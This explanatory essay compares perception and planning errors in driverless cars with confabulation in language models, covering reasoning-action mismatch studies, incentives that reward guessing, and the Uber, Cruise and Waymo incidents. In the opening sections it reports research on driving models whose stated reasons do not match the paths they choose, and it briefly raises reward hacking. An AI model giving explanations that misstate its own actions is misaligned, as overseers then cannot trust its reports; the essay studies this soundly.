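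### When the reason and the path disagree

A model's stated reason can match its path without influencing it, because the model may derive both from the same images. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested for influence by changing the reasons that four models had written and measuring how far the paths moved. It subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording and compared the rest with the effect of blanking the cameras.

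A model called AutoVLA gave reasons that usually described its planned path correctly, but their content had little effect on the path. In 187 of 202 scenes, the path went to the side the model had stated. On the same set of recordings, replacing the stated decision with one from another scene moved the path by an average of only 1 centimetre more than rewording the decision did. Blanking the cameras moved it 2.4 metres.

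Alpamayo 1.5 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Rewriting its decision moved the path 0.64 metres more than rewording did, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance.

That last result probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the test classified paths only by whether they ended to the left or right of the car's initial heading. A car going 10 m/s around a bend of 500-metre radius moves about 4 metres sideways in 6.4 seconds. If the road bends right, a car that correctly edges half a metre left within its lane still ends up well to the right of that heading.

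In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) avoided this problem by having people judge 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons and paths in context. The judges rejected 50 of the reasons, 43 of them because the scene did not support them. In one case, the model planned to keep its distance from a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was actually in the next lane. The judges found 61 of 75 reasons for keeping to a lane sound, but only 16 of 42 reasons for changing lanes.

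The model gave 100 sound reasons, but 26 of them did not match the path it chose. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates do not measure how often the problem would occur in ordinary driving.

Despite the mismatch, the models do respond to what is in front of them. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, the new explanation no longer mentioned it. But the path did not always match the new explanation.

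### Training and checking for agreement

NVIDIA tried to reduce the mismatch with reinforcement learning. A program converted each path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and rewarded the model when the actions matched its stated decision. The table shows the results for a small version of Alpamayo-R1.

| What the training rewarded | Quality of reasons (0 to 5) | Reasons matching the path | Average path error | Close encounters |
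|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Good reasons | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Good reasons that match the path | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| The same, plus a safe path | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good reasons made the explanations more convincing but less accurate about what the car would do. Adding a reward for agreement between the explanation and the car's actions fixed much of this. The 85 per cent figure may overstate that agreement if NVIDIA measured it using the same simple rules that it used for the reward.

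A car can also check while driving whether its stated reason matches its planned path. Yu and colleagues tested language models on this check. The models did better when they were also given the path's position relative to the lanes, which helps distinguish a lane change from an ordinary bend. With that information, their F1 scores, which penalise both missed mismatches and false alarms, rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82.

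False alarms were still common, and a path that matches its stated reasons can still be unsafe. In a separate set of hazardous scenes, 5 of the 15 unsafe paths matched their stated reasons, so even a perfect check for mismatches would have missed them.

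## Are these errors the same kind of failure as confabulation in language models?

A vision-language model that receives a black frame and writes that the road is clear makes the same mistake as a chatbot that invents a date of birth. Both state something specific that their input does not support. Most driving errors are harder to classify. Uber's software, for example, measured Elaine Herzberg's position for more than five seconds before the car hit her, so it had evidence of her presence. Researchers also disagree about what "hallucination" and "confabulation" mean, and some definitions cover nearly every perception error a car can make.

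### What counts as a hallucination?

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response. "Confident" means only that the answer expresses no doubt, so a wrong answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" does not count.

They divide hallucinations into two types by rewording the question, usually about ten times. If the model answers any version correctly, the error is a semantic illusion. The name comes from research on people, who often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the story is about Noah. If the model answers every version wrong and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation, and the model probably lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it.

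Other researchers use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) uses the word only for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, such as when a model names the right target of a drug on one run and the wrong one on the next. Kim and colleagues would call that a semantic illusion. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) still applies the word to answers that vary between runs, so usage remains split. Confabulation can also mean, more broadly, a fluent, confident statement that is false and that the model's evidence does not support. This meaning covers both uses and is more useful for comparing chatbots with cars.

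Nascimento and colleagues, who injected errors into a simulated car, took "hallucination" from psychology, where it means a perception that has no external cause but seems as real as a genuine one. They use the word for false information that reaches the planner, whatever caused it. A phantom car fits the psychological definition well, but their six types of hallucination also include missed cars and delayed information, where the system perceives something real late or not at all. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) likewise uses the term both for detecting an obstacle that does not exist and for failing to detect a real one.

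The table applies the two definitions to driving errors. Kim and colleagues wrote their definition for text, so in the last column each entry in the scene model counts as an answer.

| Driving error | Nascimento and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom detection | Included | Included if the confidence score is high |
| Missed detection | Included | Unclear, because the software gives no answer about the object |
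| Wrong class | Included | Included, unless the class is "unknown" |
| Wrong position | Included | Included if the stated margin of error is too small |
| Wrong forecast | Excluded, because it arises after perception | Included if the forecast had a high probability |
| Closed lane recognised but ranked too low | Excluded | Excluded, because the scene model is correct |

Neither definition depends on why the error happened. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) do consider the cause in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*. They write that ordinary mistakes and hallucinations can both produce wrong output, but only hallucinations are confident and unfounded. Many of a car's errors are confident, so the dispute is mainly about whether they are unfounded.

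### The case for likeness

In a 2023 essay for IEEE Spectrum, Missy Cummings made the best-known case that these errors are the same kind of failure as confabulation. She argues that driving software and language models work on the same principles. A language model uses the text it trained on to guess the next word, and driving software uses labelled images to guess what an object is and how to get around it. Neither understands the situation, so both fail when the world differs from their training data. The failures are also hard to predict. A car may behave differently on the same stretch of road when the angle of the sun changes, much as a chatbot may change its answer when somebody reorders the words of a question.

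In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Cummings calls false object detections "hallucinations" and writes that, as with generative AI, nobody agrees on why or when they happen. She concedes that a self-driving car does not necessarily contain generative AI, "at least for now". Some cars now do, including Li Auto cars with a vision-language-action model.

Her central point about training data is right. The Waymo cars that hit a pickup being towed backwards relied on a pattern that is nearly always correct, as does a chatbot that makes up a typical career for a little-known scientist. Both kinds of network can also assign a high probability to a prediction when the input is unlike anything in their training data.

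Confident errors are hard to catch in both self-driving cars and language models. Kim and colleagues tested seven methods that use signs of uncertainty to detect hallucinations. When they told the language models they could answer "I don't know", a few confabulations remained, and the methods missed half of them on average. Similarly, when all five detectors missed the partly hidden stop sign, they agreed with each other, so comparing them gave no warning.

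Her claim about randomness is weaker. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings says that neural networks are nondeterministic by design, so the same question gets a different answer each time. A chatbot's answers vary mainly because the program picks each word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. An ordinary detector has no such step, so it gives the same detections for the same frame, apart from tiny rounding differences. Its detections may change when the sun moves because the car gets a different image. Engineers can therefore usually reproduce an error by replaying the recorded sensor data, which makes the cause easier to find.

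### The case for difference

Some driving software now includes a language model, and some forecasters generate movement step by step, as language models generate words. Guidehouse Insights' *Automated driving isn't magic and shouldn't be treated as such* calls the networks in language models and self-driving cars "conceptually similar (but not identical)". That is closer to the truth than the view of some critics, who reject the comparison completely. New Geography's 2025 opinion piece *Do Driverless Cars Hallucinate Electric Sheep?* goes too far in calling language models and autonomous vehicles "very different things" that share only the label "artificial intelligence".

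Steven Shladover, an engineer who helped found a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, bases his objection on safety. In his 2024 Scientific American article, *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, he calculates that American drivers have one fatal crash in about 3.6 million hours and one injury crash in about 61,000 hours. Driving software therefore has to be far more dependable than a chatbot, and he wants explicit safety rules built around the parts that learn from data. This is a good argument for stricter regulation, but it does not show that the errors are different in kind, because a detector that mistakes a shadow for a lorry makes the same error in a video game as on a motorway.

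The strongest argument for a difference is that cars have evidence from sensors that language models lack. In *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, a theoretical essay with no experiments, Barros (2025) points out that language models have no direct contact with the world through senses, whereas people can check one sense against another or turn on a light. The essay compares language models with people, but the argument also applies to cars. A chatbot without web access cannot check a stranger's date of birth, while a car has several sensors pointed at the road and gets new readings many times a second. If the car is wrong about an object in plain view, its software has usually misread or discarded evidence that it had.

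This argument does not cover everything a car has to estimate. The sensors can't measure a cyclist behind a lorry, so the software has to make an assumption. Some language models can also search the web or run the code they write, and Gao and colleagues describe running code as one way to catch hallucinations in it. The important difference is therefore whether the system had evidence when it made the error. Chatbots and cars can make both kinds of error, but a car makes far more of its errors with evidence.

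### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confabulation to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The paper shows that a model that does this well will produce some false statements even if every sentence in the collection is true.

Their proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Leaving out some small correction terms, they show that

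rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of wrong judgements.

Nothing else about a person reveals their date of birth, for example, so a model that has never come across the date cannot distinguish the right day from the 364 wrong ones. If it answers, it will usually be wrong. The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many do not appear at all. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

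This part of the account applies only loosely to driving. Driving recordings also leave out many rare things, but most of them follow a pattern. Even if the training data has no sofa lying in the road, lidar can detect one as a solid object, and the car can avoid it without identifying it. Other people's choices are closer to birthdays, because they can't always be inferred from a pattern. If the driver ahead could turn either way at a fork and has given no sign of which, a forecaster can at best assign the right probability to each turn.

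In the second stage, developers could train the model to answer "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models on a test of factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

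A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so the model should answer only when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce guessing. Four leading models each answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. GPT-5's share of right answers fell from 49 to 42 per cent. Judging by its published scores, its share of wrong answers fell much further, from 44 to 14 per cent. Many users would prefer the version that abstains, but it ranks lower on an ordinary accuracy test.

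Other experiments support the idea that incentives matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" during training, which significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an instruction to admit uncertainty cut the share of errors that were confabulations from 36 to 4 per cent. For most of these questions, the models could express doubt but did so only when instructed. The share that were semantic illusions barely changed, from 62 to 64 per cent.

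It is still unclear how much of the confabulation in language models comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but do not use experiments to separate their effects.

### Can a car abstain?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a language model can abstain when it is uncertain. A moving car's planner has to choose a speed and a path in every cycle. The closest it can get to abstaining is to slow down or stop, which is riskier than declining to answer a question.

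The formula for guessing also applies to this choice. If driving on counts as answering "the road is clear", a right answer avoids the harm of a needless stop, *F*, and a wrong one causes the harm of a crash, *M*. The penalty *L* is then *M*/*F*. This is the earlier rule for when to brake, restated as a rule for when to drive on. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should drive on only when it is more than about 99.9 per cent sure that the road is clear.

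Most tests of language models set *L*, the penalty for a wrong answer, at zero. The highest penalty that Kalai and colleagues tried was 9, which means a model should answer only if it is more than 90 per cent confident. There is therefore a much stronger reason for a driverless car not to guess that the road is clear. But the car must also avoid stopping too often, because a needless stop can cause a rear-end crash. A language model that abstains in these tests scores zero, though a chatbot that says "I don't know" may annoy its user.

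Some of the scores used to develop driving software also reward guessing. The best-of-six score for forecasts gives full credit if one of six predicted paths is right and deducts nothing for the other five, like an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Missed objects are a different problem, because many scene models represent an undetected cyclist the same way as an empty road, while a language model can distinguish "no" from "I don't know".

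Companies are also under pressure to make their cars stop less. In *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, published in The Conversation, researchers who study how these cars interact with other road users complain that the cars block traffic because they cannot handle many ordinary situations. Cummings calls stopping under uncertainty an important safety feature, but adds that stopped cars can block roads for hours and keep out emergency vehicles. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo chose to make its cars cross dark junctions more decisively, which shows that the disruption caused by stopping affects how these companies design their software.

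Driving therefore involves some of the same incentives, but they are harder to correct. Developers can reward a language model for abstaining and accept a few more unanswered questions, whereas making a car more willing to stop reduces one danger and increases another.

### Six points of comparison

The table compares a chatbot that answers from memory with a driverless car.

| | Chatbot | Driverless car |
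|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | A fact that the model never learned or cannot retrieve | A misread measurement, a wrong assumption about something hidden or a wrong forecast |
| Contrary evidence at the time | Usually none, unless the question contains it | Often available from another sensor or an earlier reading |
| Option to abstain | "I don't know", usually at little cost | Slowing or stopping, which delays traffic and can cause a crash |
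| Speed of correction by the world | Days or years, if ever | Usually seconds |
| Who can notice the error | A reader who checks the answer | Mainly other software on board, because remote staff and passengers can rarely act in time |
| Reversibility of harm | Usually good, if somebody checks before acting | Good for a brief slowdown, but none for a death |

Fast correction helps only if it comes early enough. In simulations by Nascimento and colleagues, delaying the planner's information by a fraction of a second significantly raised the odds of a collision. If a missed object stays out of the scene model for too long, the error is corrected only when the car hits it. Correcting the design takes longer. Waymo needed weeks to find and fix the error that made its cars drive past school buses.

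The last three rows depend on how people use the system as well as on the kind of system. If a language model writes code and runs it, an error message can reveal an invented command within seconds. A false answer can also do permanent harm, for example if a doctor relies on it. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift.

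### The pedestrian, the bus and the school bus

The three cases resemble confabulation to different degrees. Uber's software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never as a pedestrian. Under Kim and colleagues' strict rule, this might not count as a hallucination. All the labels were wrong, but "other" meant an unknown object, so that label in effect signaled uncertainty, although the planner made poor use of it.

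The software's confident error was to forecast that the pedestrian would stay out of the way. Her earlier positions contradicted that forecast, but the software stopped using them each time it reclassified her. New measurements kept giving it chances to correct the error, and the operator who could have noticed it was looking at her phone. Slowing down early would have had almost no downside, while the harm from not doing so was permanent. Calling this a confabulation would hide the most useful lesson, which is that engineers had designed the software to discard the evidence and to make a fixed assumption about where objects in each class would go. More training data might have improved the classification, but it would not have changed either rule.

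The articulated bus is a closer match. Cruise's software could not detect the front half, so it made the plausible assumption that the front was still moving, much as a chatbot fills a gap in its knowledge. However, this assumption conflicted with what the car could detect, because the rear half was slowing down and the two halves are joined. The nearest equivalent in a language model is an answer that contradicts the question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word contains only one. Cruise's car could easily have abstained by ignoring the hidden half and keeping its distance from the visible one. Instead, it corrected its error too late to stop, and no remote worker could have stepped in quickly enough.

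Cummings describes the bus error as a missed detection, in which the software filtered out the rear section of the bus. Even by her account, the sensors had detected the bus, so it is misleading to compare the error to that of a chatbot that lacks the relevant fact.

The Waymo cars that passed school buses are the hardest to classify. They wrongly calculated that they were blocking the bus, although its flashing lights and stop arm were evidence that they should wait. For a car that had already stopped, staying still was the equivalent of abstaining and would have been right. Bystanders saw the violations and cameras recorded them, which led to citations. Waymo reported no collisions linked to the defect, so the harm was reversible.

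The account of incentives is more helpful here than the word "confabulation". A rule that favoured moving over waiting turned a wrong forecast into a dangerous action, a little like a test that gives more credit for a doubtful answer than for no answer. The likeness is limited because Kalai and colleagues describe how tests influence a model's development, whereas this rule directly affected a moving car.

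### Does "hallucination" explain phantom braking?

People use the word "confabulation" most often for phantom braking, and it partly fits, because the software can report a stopped lorry on an empty road and may do so with high confidence. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving System* (2025) gives the similar example of a car that stops abruptly for a pedestrian who does not exist.

But the word suggests that the software made up the object without any cause, and most known triggers, such as shadows and overhead signs, are real. Cummings suggests that if shadows in tunnels make false detections more likely, much brighter headlights could remove the shadows. That remedy could work only because the error has a physical cause on the road, unlike a birthday invented by a language model.

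The word also groups events that need different remedies. Zoox's cars braked for a real cyclist and a real motorcyclist after mispredicting their movements, so a better detector would not have helped. A car may also brake because it has correctly calculated a small risk. Nearly all such stops will be needless, but the car has made no confident false claim, so it has not hallucinated by Kim and colleagues' definition.

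These distinctions affect how many crashes people blame on phantoms. In her position paper, Cummings writes that missed detections caused about 10 per cent of crashes and false detections caused twice as many. False detections would then account for about a fifth of all crashes, though she adds that the exact number is unknown. Any crash in which the car braked for a real road user, as Zoox's did, would not belong in that count.
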